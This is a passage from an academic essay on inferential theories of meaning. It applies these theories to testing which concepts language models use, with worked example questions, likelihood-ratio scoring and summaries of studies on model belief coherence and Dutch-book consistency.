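The first objection is less serious for a test than for a theory of meaning. A tester can count the sentences on which a model and competent speakers agree, assuming at first that the other words in those sentences have their usual meanings. The tester can then use other questions to check that assumption for ANIMAL or DANGEROUS, but never for every word at once, so the result for SNAKE always depends on assumptions about related concepts.

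### An expert who rejects the rule

Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that even a small core demands too much. If any inference is essential to understanding "if", it is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and P to Q. Yet the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to it in 1985. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. Someone who knew this had good reason to believe two things:

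- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads from these to "if Reagan does not win, Anderson will". But that person had no reason to believe this, because Carter was the likely winner if Reagan lost. McGee concluded that modus ponens is not strictly valid. Many logicians disagree, but none would say McGee doesn't understand the word "if".

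A defender of the core could reply that it needs only the rule for simple conditionals, which McGee accepts. He rejects the rule only when one conditional contains another. Williamson thinks a similar case can be made against any proposed inference. One of his invented characters rejects even "every vixen is a vixen", because he thinks "every vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are no foxes. He is wrong about foxes and perhaps about logic, but he speaks English as well as anyone else.

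Such people may still feel inclined to make the inference even though they reject it, just as someone may still see two lines as unequal after measuring them and finding that they match. But this inclination might fade after years of believing the theory, and they would still understand the word.

Slurs are a more familiar example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from an earlier paper by Williamson. On one account, to grasp the word "Boche" is to infer "x is Boche" from "x is German", and "x is cruel" from "x is Boche". Most people refuse to make these inferences, yet they find the word offensive because they understand it. Understanding this word may consist in knowing what its users would infer. A test question can therefore ask what a speaker's remark implies without asking the model to agree with it.

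### Arthritis in the thigh

In 1979, Tyler Burge described a patient who has many correct beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it in his wrists and fingers for years, that it makes joints stiff, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. Then he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

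It is natural to say that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, and so had the concept all along. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and the same thoughts running through his head, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There his remark would be true and would express a different concept, only because other people use the word differently.

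Inferential accounts have a plausible reply to Burge's case. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a theorist can say that the inferences of the whole community, including its medical experts, fix the meaning of "arthritis". The patient has the concept because he is willing to be corrected by those experts, so he does not have to make every correct inference himself.

His reaction to the doctor suggests a follow-up for a test. When a model gives a wrong answer, the tester can supply the correct fact and see whether the model adjusts its other answers to fit. The tester should also supply some false corrections, because a model that accepts every correction is not deferring to experts in particular.

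No single inference can therefore determine whether someone has a concept. McGee would fail a question on modus ponens, and the patient would fail one about thighs, although both have the concepts in question. One correct answer is not enough either, as the haiku example showed. A test can usefully measure a profile of how someone handles many inferences, covering the grounds for applying the concept, the consequences of applying it, the things it rules out and the circumstances in which a usual inference fails.

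The pattern of errors in a profile matters as well as their number. Burge's patient makes one mistake and otherwise reasons about arthritis as other people do. Someone who used "arthritis" for any lasting pain would make several connected mistakes, about thighs, headaches and toothache, while still correctly inferring that arthritis hurts.

### Roles as sets of contexts

Brandom and Ulf Hlobil's implication-space semantics describes mathematically what a complete profile would contain. They designed it for material inferences that new information can defeat. For example, chest pain suggests a heart attack until the patient's tests come back normal (Hlobil 2026, *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics*).

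The theory starts with a set of sentences $B$. A candidate implication is a pair $\langle \Gamma, \Delta \rangle$, where $\Gamma$ (the premises) and $\Delta$ (the conclusions) are sets of sentences from $B$. The set $I$ contains the good implications. On one reading, an implication is good if one may not assert everything in $\Gamma$ while denying everything in $\Delta$.

Each candidate implication has a *range of subjunctive robustness*, which is the set of additions that result in a good implication:

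$$\mathrm{RSR}(\Gamma, \Delta) = \{\langle X, Y \rangle : \langle \Gamma \cup X,\ \Delta \cup Y \rangle \in I\}.$$

The range of the implication $\langle \{a\}, \varnothing \rangle$, which has the sentence $a$ as its only premise and no conclusion, determines the role of $a$ as a premise. This range contains every context (a set of further premises and conclusions) that forms a good implication when combined with $\langle \{a\}, \varnothing \rangle$. The range of $\langle \varnothing, \{a\} \rangle$ determines the role of $a$ as a conclusion in the same way. Two sentences have the same role as premises, or as conclusions, exactly when the corresponding ranges are the same. The content of a sentence is the pair of its two roles.

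Here is a toy example with three sentences, adapted from one of Hlobil's:

- **C**: Nina signed a contract to pay Max $1,000.
- **D**: Max threatened to hurt Nina unless she signed.
- **P**: Nina must pay Max $1,000.

Assume that an implication is good whenever the same sentence appears in both its premises and its conclusions. Assume also that C implies P, that nobody may accept C while denying both D and P, and that no other implication is good. C and D together do not imply P, because threats undermine the contract. The table shows whether P follows from various premises, before and after one more sentence is added.

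| Premises already present | No addition | Add C | Add D | Add P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | no | no | yes |
| C and D | no | no | no | yes |

Each of the last three columns shows part of one sentence's role as a premise. In the second row, P follows from C before anything is added. This context is still in the range of C, because the range contains every context where the implication is good with C present, whether or not C is what makes it good. It is not in the range of D, because adding D defeats the inference.

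The table covers only contexts in which P is the sole conclusion and is not already a premise. Eight possible sets of premises and eight possible sets of conclusions make 64 contexts, 50 of which are in the range of C as a premise. In 46 of these, the implication is good only because the same sentence is both a premise and a conclusion, so they would be in the range whatever the sentences meant. The other four depend on what contracts do. A test should concentrate on contexts like these four and the one in which a threat defeats the inference.

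Brandom's *Handout for Lecture 3 Roles and Reasons* calls the goodness of an implication its extension, and the range of added premises under which it stays good its intension. A tester can learn about the extension of a single implication from one correct answer, but needs many questions with varied premises to learn about its intension.

The theory makes holism precise but does not remove it. Suppose Max believes that a contract binds people even if they signed it under threat. For him, C and D together do imply P. This difference changes the roles of C and D as premises and the role of P as a conclusion, so Max gives all three sentences different contents than Nina's lawyer does. Hlobil says that the theory does not decide which material implications are good, and its users must supply those. The theory does offer a response to Fodor and Lepore on compositionality, and Hlobil reports that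 Jaroslav Peregrin used a version of it in 2025 to argue that inferential roles are compositional.

Hlobil shows that when one claim implies a second, and the second implies a third, the first does not always imply the third. In the toy example, C implies P. By ordinary logic, P implies "if D, then P". If implications always chained together, C would imply "if D, then P". But in Hlobil's system this amounts to saying that C and D together imply P, which is false. Similarly, a penguin is a bird, and a bird can normally fly, but it doesn't follow that a penguin can fly. Anyone who writes a multi-step question therefore has to check both that each step is good and that the final conclusion follows from the starting point.

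The 2026 paper extends the theory to statements about "everything", which need similar care. A general statement implies particular ones, but it does not support every conclusion that they support. For example, if one of the two beer bottles in a fridge is empty, it is reasonable to conclude that there is still beer left. That conclusion fails if every bottle in the fridge is empty.

### Twin Earth

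All of a person's inferences together might still not determine what their words refer to. In 1975, Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, which he called XYZ. Sally on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both infer "that is water" from "that is the clear, odourless liquid in lakes and rivers", and they agree on every other inference. But Sally's word refers to H₂O, while her double's refers to XYZ. If reference is part of meaning, then two people can make the same inferences with a word and mean different things by it.

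Suppose someone trained one language model on everything written on Earth before people knew any chemistry, and trained another in the same way on the identical text from Twin Earth. The two models would have the same weights and give the same answers to every question, so no inferential test could distinguish between them.

Block responds by dividing meaning into two parts. Narrow meaning depends only on what is inside the thinker's head, and a second factor connects it to the world. Block thinks inferential role is most plausible as an account of narrow meaning, which Sally and her double share. He also uses this idea to answer Fodor and Lepore, arguing that inferences can fix a narrow meaning without being analytic. He admits nobody has worked the theory out successfully. Critics object that thoughts are true or false and concern things outside the head, so narrow content may not really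 be content.

On Harman's broader account of roles, Sally's role for "water" includes seeing and drinking H₂O, and her double's includes seeing and drinking XYZ. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account has a problem too, because Sally may not know what she is thinking if the chemistry of water partly determines her concept. Some philosophers instead reject Putnam's intuition and say that both women mean "clear, odourless liquid".

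Block regards his theory and Harman's as equivalent. The choice between them makes little difference to a tester, because text questions do not test connections to the world.

### Whether a model's words refer

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words can refer even though the model has never seen anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, discusses their argument using a character called Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, because Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who already used it to refer to him. Language models learned their words from text that people wrote, and Mandelkern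 and Linzen think this connects the models' words to their history of use.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker also needs an intention to use the word as others do. If Lucy used "Peano" as a name for her pet aardvark, she would no longer be referring to the mathematician. They add that whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. On their account, the intention can simply be a concept that explains why the speaker said the sentence, and it doesn't have to be conscious. They argue that language models have no such concepts, because the models' training concerns only statistical relations between tokens.

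They support their argument with the claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means in the sentence. This is wrong, or at least incomplete, because it is true only of the vector the model starts with. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the vectors in later layers vary with the context. Experiments can test whether these later vectors help to explain what the model writes, and a later section describes some of these experiments.

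Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument that does not depend on how models encode ambiguous words. Imagine a community that uses exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means something quite different by them. If its writers produced the same text as ours, a model trained on their text would have the same weights as one trained on ours. The model's internal workings would therefore not determine what its words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this, because on their view the history of the words determines their meaning. The two sides disagree about whether that history is enough to give a model's words meaning without an intention.

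They make a similar argument about the word "and", where an inferential account should be at its strongest. An electronic circuit can be built to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, which matches the pattern of inferences for AND, yet the circuit might be controlling the lights in a building. They say a model's "and" expresses AND only if the sentences on either side of it already mean something. An inferentialist would answer that those sentences get their meaning in the same way, from a much larger network of inferences that no lighting circuit has. The two sides disagree about whether a large enough network of relations can ever be sufficient for meaning.

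Grindrod thinks that much of this debate applies the wrong theories. Philosophers have usually asked whether language models meet the conditions for having meaningful *thoughts*, and Grindrod doubts that they do. Theories of meaningful *words* differ because a speaker's words depend on a language that already exists. Grindrod argues that models can use names meaningfully by drawing on this language, even though they cannot keep a name attached to its bearer as some people do.

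Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models have both inferential roles and reference, and that reference can come from internal structure as well as external sources. The vector spaces that models learn for two languages are similar enough that researchers can match them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Models trained on text also arrange concepts similarly to image models. Søgaard concludes that text models have at least weak reference, which connects words to some other representation of the world, such as images.

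This evidence shows that the models have learned a rich structure, but it does not clearly show that their words refer to things in the world. Two languages could match in structure just because their speakers draw similar inferences. The structure would also fit XYZ and H₂O equally well, so it does not determine which of them "water" refers to in the Twin Earth case.

Søgaard's objection to relying on history alone is more persuasive. If learning from people's text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would understand language. Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that their claim is about reference, which requires very little understanding, as Lucy's case shows. But if they are right, a model could refer to arthritis while reasoning about it very badly, and we would still need inferential tests to find out how well it understands the concept.

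### Answering for what one says

Some philosophers who accept that inference gives concepts their content raise a different objection. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, follows Brandom in treating inference as part of a social practice. When Nina tells Max that she will pay him, she commits herself to what follows from this, and Max can ask what entitles her to say it. If she turns out to have no money, she has to take the claim back or explain herself. On this view, a speaker has concepts only by being answerable for claims in this way.

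Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. A model may produce the same inferences as a competent speaker, but Sambrotta says it does so because training has adjusted it to statistical patterns. Children learn to speak among people who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them to it. Developers also correct models by training them on human feedback, but Sambrotta thinks this only adjusts the statistics, and concludes that the models' outputs are simulations of assertions. Sambrotta also rejects the suggestion that models are in an intermediate position, like children who have just begun to talk, because they would then have to be partly sensitive to norms of inference.

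The argument about training is the weakest part. As Piantadosi and Hill point out, how a system was trained does not settle how its internal states ended up related. Søgaard adds that models do not have enough memory to store most of their training text, so they have to find another way to predict it, which may include learning which inferences are good. Training rewarded likely words, but it does not follow that a model responds only to how likely words are.

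Defenders of models can also appeal to Brandom's own claim that social practices create these norms. People already ask models for reasons, challenge their answers and expect them to withdraw mistakes. Perhaps a speaker becomes answerable when a community treats it as answerable. Models could then become answerable without any change in how they work.

Sambrotta's best response is that a commitment has to belong to someone who can be held to it. A person who withdraws a claim on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday has done something wrong. A model may do this every day, because a conversation does not change its weights, and nobody thinks it has broken its word. Giving models a lasting memory might weaken this contrast, but a model could remember a claim without being responsible for it.

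Sambrotta holds that no amount of correct output could show that a model has this kind of responsibility. The objection doesn't conflict with any test result, because a test measures whether a model's answers fit the inferential role of a concept. A test can still examine behaviour that such responsibility would normally produce. For example, the tester can get a model to make a claim, lead it through several steps to a consequence it rejects, and see whether it withdraws the claim, finds fault with one of the steps, or keeps asserting the claim while rejecting the consequence.

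## Building and scoring a set of multi-step questions

Suppose a tester wants to know which concept a language model uses when it reads the word "majority". The model might use MAJORITY, which applies only to more than half of the votes, or PLURALITY, which applies to the largest share even when that is less than half. Since a correct definition would settle little, this invented question makes the model use whichever concept it has:

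> The town of Fenwick is electing a mayor. If no candidate wins a majority of the votes cast, the top two candidates meet in a runoff a week later. The town hires 20 staff for each election day and pays each of them $500 a day. In the first round, Adams gets 40% of the votes, Baker 35% and Cole 25%. How much does the town pay its election staff in total?

A MAJORITY user reasons that nobody has more than half the votes, so there will be a runoff on a second election day and the bill is $20,000. A PLURALITY user reasons that Adams has won, so one day is enough and the bill is $10,000. They disagree about whether Adams has a majority, which neither the question nor the answer states. If the votes had split 55/30/15, both would have answered $10,000.

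### Choosing the rival concepts

The tester has to name the rival concept before writing the question, because the rival determines which numbers are worth using. The obvious rival is PLURALITY. Another is the idea that exactly half is enough. *Quantification in ordinary language* (2011) argues that "most of" suggests a vague proportion well above half and so differs from "the majority of", though textbooks usually treat the two as equivalent. "At least 60%" can represent this third rival. The table shows what each concept implies for Fenwick's bill.

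| First-round votes | MAJORITY | PLURALITY | At least half | At least 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/30/15 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 40/35/25 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 50/30/20 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

No two columns match, so three questions are enough to separate these four concepts. The 40/35/25 question alone would rule out only PLURALITY. A fifth concept, "half plus one", matches MAJORITY on all three questions if the number of votes is even. The two concepts differ when the number is odd. For example, 16 votes out of 31 is more than half but less than half plus one.

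A model may also answer wrongly because it has connected a word to a different concept. Dictionary.com defines *majority* as "more than half", but also as the winner's margin, so a candidate with 600 of 1,000 votes can have a majority of 100. Its British definitions mention a "relative majority", another name for a plurality. To check for this, the tester can replace "a majority" in the Fenwick question with "more than half". If the model's answer changes from $10,000 to $20,000, it can reason with MAJORITY but had connected the word to something else.

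### Writing the questions

The runoff question tests the grounds for applying MAJORITY. Other questions should test what follows from a majority and what a majority rules out.

In an example question about consequences, Adams wins a majority of the 900 votes in a three-way race, and a sponsor gives the library $2 for every vote that went to a losing candidate. What is the most the library could receive? A MAJORITY user works out that Adams has at least 451 votes, leaving at most 449 for the others, and answers $898. A PLURALITY user thinks Adams could have won with 301 votes, leaving 599 for the others, and answers $1,198.

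*Variable types for meaning assembly* (2012) describes using exclusion to refute a claim that "the majority of" a group has some property. The claim is false if more than half of the group has another property that never overlaps with the first. Suppose a donor has promised $5,000 to the library if Adams wins a majority, and 52% of voters chose someone else. How much could the library get? A MAJORITY user answers $0. A PLURALITY user answers up to $5,000, because Adams's 48% could still be the largest share. The MAJORITY answer is the smaller one here and the larger one in the runoff question. A set of questions should include both kinds, or a model that tends towards large totals could look like a MAJORITY user.

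The donor question also avoids a weakness of the runoff question. Fenwick's runoff rule would be almost pointless if "majority" meant the largest share, so a model that normally uses PLURALITY might work out the intended meaning from the rule. It might also have learned that a three-way split usually leads to a second round. The tester can check whether a model relies on this pattern by adding an exception. If Baker withdraws and Fenwick's rules then cancel the runoff, a model that uses MAJORITY answers $10,000, but a model that relies on the pattern still answers $20,000.

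If every question is about elections, a good score may show only that the model knows about elections. The tester should therefore vary the subject (shareholder meetings, juries, a choir choosing a concert date) and the wording. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this on a large scale for decisions under uncertainty. In one of their examples, a model reads about a student and decides whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is worth offering if the probability of dropping out is at least

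$$\frac{100}{100+1000} \approx 0.091.$$

Choosing the right action requires this threshold, but the question never states it. Yamin and colleagues wrote each decision in eight equivalent ways, including as an insurance purchase, a bet and a trade. With 200 cases, five pairs of costs and two repetitions, this made 16,000 prompts. They also asked for the probability separately, before mentioning any costs, so they could tell whether a model had changed its estimate because of the costs or had kept its estimate and chosen the wrong action.

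When they trained small models on these decisions, they held out some subjects and some of the eight forms, and also tested the models on those. A tester who adjusts a prompt's wording until it works for elections should also check it on subjects not used in the adjustment.

Fenwick is an invented town because a model may remember whether a real election went to a runoff. For the same reason, Barman, Naim and Asher paired 214 school mathematics problems with variants that have the same structure but a different story and numbers (*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, 2026). They asked models to write the general function behind a problem and to apply it to the variant's numbers. This tests finding the rule separately from using it.

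### Scoring the answers

Even a competent MAJORITY user sometimes makes a mistake, and a PLURALITY user sometimes reaches the MAJORITY answer by accident. Suppose a MAJORITY user gives the MAJORITY answer with probability 0.85 and a PLURALITY user gives it with probability 0.10. (A tester could estimate these rates by asking the same questions with one rule or the other spelled out.) If a model gives the MAJORITY answer to 7 questions out of 10, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

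$$\frac{0.85^7 \times 0.15^3}{0.10^7 \times 0.90^3} \approx 15{,}000.$$

This set of answers is about 15,000 times as probable from a model that uses MAJORITY as from one that uses PLURALITY. The tester multiplies this ratio by the odds before the test to get the new odds that the model uses MAJORITY rather than PLURALITY. A tester who first thought PLURALITY was 100 times as likely should now favour MAJORITY by about 150 to 1.

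This calculation treats all other answers alike, but the ratio should depend on what they were. Suppose a MAJORITY user gives the PLURALITY answer 5% of the time and an unrelated number 10% of the time, while a PLURALITY user gives the PLURALITY answer 80% of the time and an unrelated number 10% of the time. If the model's other three answers were unrelated numbers, perhaps from bad arithmetic, they would not favour either concept, and the ratio would be about 3.2 million. If all three were PLURALITY answers, the ratio would be about 780.

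A ratio of 15,000 to 1 sounds decisive, but it compares only two possibilities. A third is a model that gives the MAJORITY answer 70% of the time. The probability of the ten answers is then

$$0.70^7 \times 0.30^3 \approx 0.0022,$$

compared with about 0.0011 for the steady MAJORITY user. The 70% model explains the data about twice as well.

That comparison is slightly unfair, since the figure of 70% comes from the answers themselves. A fairer alternative is a model with a fixed but unknown rate of MAJORITY answers, where every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance. Averaged over all the rates, the probability of the answers is 1/1,320, or about 0.0008, which is a little lower than for the MAJORITY user, so ten questions are too few to decide between them. If the model gave 70 MAJORITY answers out of 100, the results would favour the unknown rate by about 150 to 1, and the tester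 would have to reject a MAJORITY user who is right 85% of the time.

A rate of 70% could have several causes. The model might use MAJORITY for 80% of the questions and PLURALITY for the rest, which is possible if parallel mechanisms compete inside it. Or it might always use MAJORITY but make more mistakes than the tester assumed, for example because errors build up over the steps.

### Independence and context

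Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the answers are independent once we know which concept the model uses. Suppose a tester writes the Fenwick question ten different ways and gets $20,000 every time. Each answer favours MAJORITY by 8.5 to 1, so multiplying gives about 2 billion to 1. But if the model would always answer all ten versions the same way, the ten answers provide no more evidence than one, and the correct ratio is still 8.5 to 1.

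Repeating a question can add even less evidence than rewording it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, a large set of forecasting questions five times each, and all five answers were identical for 95% of the questions. Repetition shows how much a model's answers vary at random, but a tester who wants more evidence about a concept needs new stories. The simplest precaution is to combine the versions of each story into a single result before multiplying.

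The tester also needs to break down the results by context, because a total of 7 out of 10 doesn't show whether the model answers differently in different contexts. Suppose seven of the ten questions were about elections and all got MAJORITY answers, while the other three were about prizes and all got PLURALITY answers. This pattern would be 216 times as likely from a model that uses MAJORITY for elections and PLURALITY for prizes as from one that consistently uses MAJORITY, and about 105 times as likely as from the 70% model. Since the tester thought of this explanation after seeing the answers, they need to check it with new questions about elections and prizes.

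*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) tested whether models' probabilities for related statements were consistent. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the median inconsistency over the main question types was 0.0001, or almost zero. In a breakdown by relation, which used only negated and reworded statements, inconsistency was zero for which city is a country's capital, but 0.43 for which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 for which of two rivers is longer. The median hid these failures because most of the pooled questions were of types on which a confident model could easily be consistent.

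### Why some rival always survives

More questions can rule out "half plus one", and others can rule out a concept that changes between elections and prizes. No finite set of questions can rule out every rival. Barman and colleagues apply an argument about this from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein to the testing of language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Everything this person has done with "plus" fits addition, but it also fits an operation that Kripke called quus:

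$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The person is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. The sceptic asks what in the person's past made 125 the right answer rather than 5. If the person has always meant plus, some fact should show that, but the person's past sums don't show it.

A tester can easily build a similar rival for MAJORITY. The rival could mean more than half in electorates of up to ten million voters and the largest share in bigger ones. A question about eleven million voters can rule this one out, but the tester can then imagine a rival that changes meaning at twelve million. If a rival assigns the same probabilities as MAJORITY to the answers to every question in the set, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, so the test doesn't change the odds between them.

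Barman and colleagues point out that testing a model on new kinds of question doesn't avoid this problem, because the new questions are another finite sample. They also consider several replies. One is that people are disposed to add, even when they meet new sums, but the sceptic can ask how anyone knows that they are disposed to add and not to quadd (to apply quus). Another is that a system may have a built-in bias towards the right rule. Barman and colleagues object that programming a model with one procedure does not give it a general ability to learn and follow rules. Kripke's own answer was that an extension is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. Barman and colleagues observe that speakers are open to this correction all the time, whereas a model's test answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgments.

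They propose testing whether models can form general rules and apply a procedure repeatedly, but these tests are also finite, so they can't answer the sceptic either. The tests are still useful because going beyond the familiar range can reveal when a model actually represents a rival concept. In their experiments, models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers up to the length of those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. This is a good reason to vary the number of voters and candidates widely when testing for MAJORITY.

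*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) gives a mathematical version of the problem. It describes a family of simple programming languages in which the meaning of "=" depends on a hidden number that differs between languages. Anyone who knows the number can easily run every program. But a procedure that can only check whether expressions are equal cannot determine in finite time which of the infinitely many meanings is in use.

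Human usage does not settle every case either. *Quantification in ordinary language* discusses the sentence "The majority of natural numbers are not prime". It sounds true, but there are infinitely many primes and infinitely many non-primes, and neither set has more members than the other. Applying "more than half" here requires a further rule, and several different rules would give the same result for every election ever held.

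Testers therefore have to choose among the remaining rival concepts on other grounds, such as simplicity. "More than half" is simpler than a concept that changes at twelve million voters, and nothing in ordinary text would lead a model to learn the second one. This is a good reason to ignore such a rival, but it is an assumption about how models learn, and the scores do not support it.

### One belief behind many answers

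A model might also seem to use one concept when asked for a number and another when asked for a decision. Research from 2026 examines this kind of problem mainly for beliefs, such as how likely a model considers something, but its methods could also apply to concepts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number could explain a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

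The test set had 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each of nine models answered 16 questions about every case. Three questions asked for the probability in different forms, and the other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decision questions formed matching sets of three. For example, a model should make the same choice whether it is told to screen at a probability of 20% or more, offered a bet that gains 4 points or loses 1, or told that a missed case is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

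Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1, and that the answers are independent once $z$ is known. The stated probability varies around $z$. The probability of choosing to act in decision $j$ follows

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j = 1)}{1-\Pr(a_j = 1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z},$$

where $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred $z$ from one group of answers and used it to predict the others.

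For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate on question forms and subject areas not used in the fitting, and adding a second hidden number did not improve them. For these models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability works well.

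The weaker models also showed framing effects. Many required a higher degree of belief to act when the action was a bet. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model may still have a single belief about each case but convert it into action differently in each form. Similarly, a model that gives MAJORITY answers in one form and PLURALITY answers in another may be using two concepts, or it may be using one concept and converting it into answers differently.

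### Which entity holds the belief

"The model believes" could refer to the trained weights, which every conversation shares, or to one conversation with its particular text. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each of 30 cases five separate times in every area. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times to get a probability. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed different reasoning still helped predict each other, but usually less well than answers that followed the same reasoning. So a model tends to hold some of the same beliefs across conversations, but it also develops some that are specific to each conversation.

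Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a larger difference when they asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the 30 scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation shared across chats. The rate may also have fallen because a single chat includes the model's earlier answers, so the model can make later answers consistent with them.

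For the same reason, a tester should ask each question about MAJORITY in a new conversation. If the questions share a conversation, the model may reuse the meaning from its first answer in later ones.

Answers that agree now may still change differently when a model gets new information. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told nine models about 64 tosses of a coin, either by listing every toss or by giving the number of heads and tails. Both versions contain the same evidence, so new tosses should change a model's estimate by the same amount in each. But judging by how far the estimates moved, the models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when listed and 9 to 151 when summarised, depending on the model. The largest models did no better than the smallest. When a model first reasoned in writing and stated the counts, it gave the 64 tosses the weight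 of 58 to 67 in either version.

### Betting tests

Filbry and colleagues used a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that Adams will win and 0.5 that Adams will not. If these are taken as fair prices for tickets that each pay 1 if the statement is true, the two tickets cost 1.1 together. Exactly one pays out, so the buyer loses 0.1 whoever wins. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that such a set of bets exists exactly when the probabilities break the rules of probability.

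Andrews and Sarkar turn this into a score. If a model gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, and a trader places a stake $b_i$ on it (negative for a bet against), the score is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{i\omega} - p_i),$$

where $M_{i\omega}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. This is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee per unit of stake, whatever happens.

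They asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the first two and a third against the last makes about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

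Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than GPT-OSS-120B, although they are newer and more capable. This does not fully agree with Smolin and Wilder's finding that coherence rises with capability, but the two studies measure different things. A model whose probabilities are all slightly too high can lose money to a trader even if a single hidden number predicts its answers very well.

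Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Profits rose when the person asking mentioned having had coffee or said their phone battery was at 70%, and rose most when they made an uninformed guess of 70% or expressed optimism. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to zero, much as the single chat did for Filbry and colleagues.

A model can also make opposite errors depending on how researchers read its answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down a probability, it rejected both in only 10 pairs but accepted both in 47. They also repeated some questions to measure random variation, which was far too small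 to explain the errors.

### Coherent but wrong

Andrews and Sarkar stress that a coherent forecast need not be accurate. Someone who is certain that every share price will rise by 150% is coherent. Smolin and Wilder's method has the same limitation. A model that judged kidney disease by age alone could give answers that a single hidden number predicts almost perfectly and would still misjudge many patients.

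More coherent models are often more accurate, but the relationship seems to depend on the subject. Andrews and Sarkar found that the more coherent of their 15 models were generally also the more accurate forecasters, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The earlier study by Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more coherent models reproduced more medical errors. A tester therefore can't use coherence in place of questions with known answers.

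Dragonevskiy's experiments show that training a model to be coherent can make it less accurate. His paper defines understanding a word as giving probabilities that a trader cannot exploit by betting on inferences that involve the word. When he trained a small model to avoid such losses, along with a basic task, two of the four runs became coherent by giving probabilities that didn't track the truth. Some of the failed models gave 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little relation to the facts. Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts largely solved the problem. Dragonevskiy accepts that a coherent believer in a flat earth would pass the betting test, which is a serious objection to treating the test as a definition of understanding.

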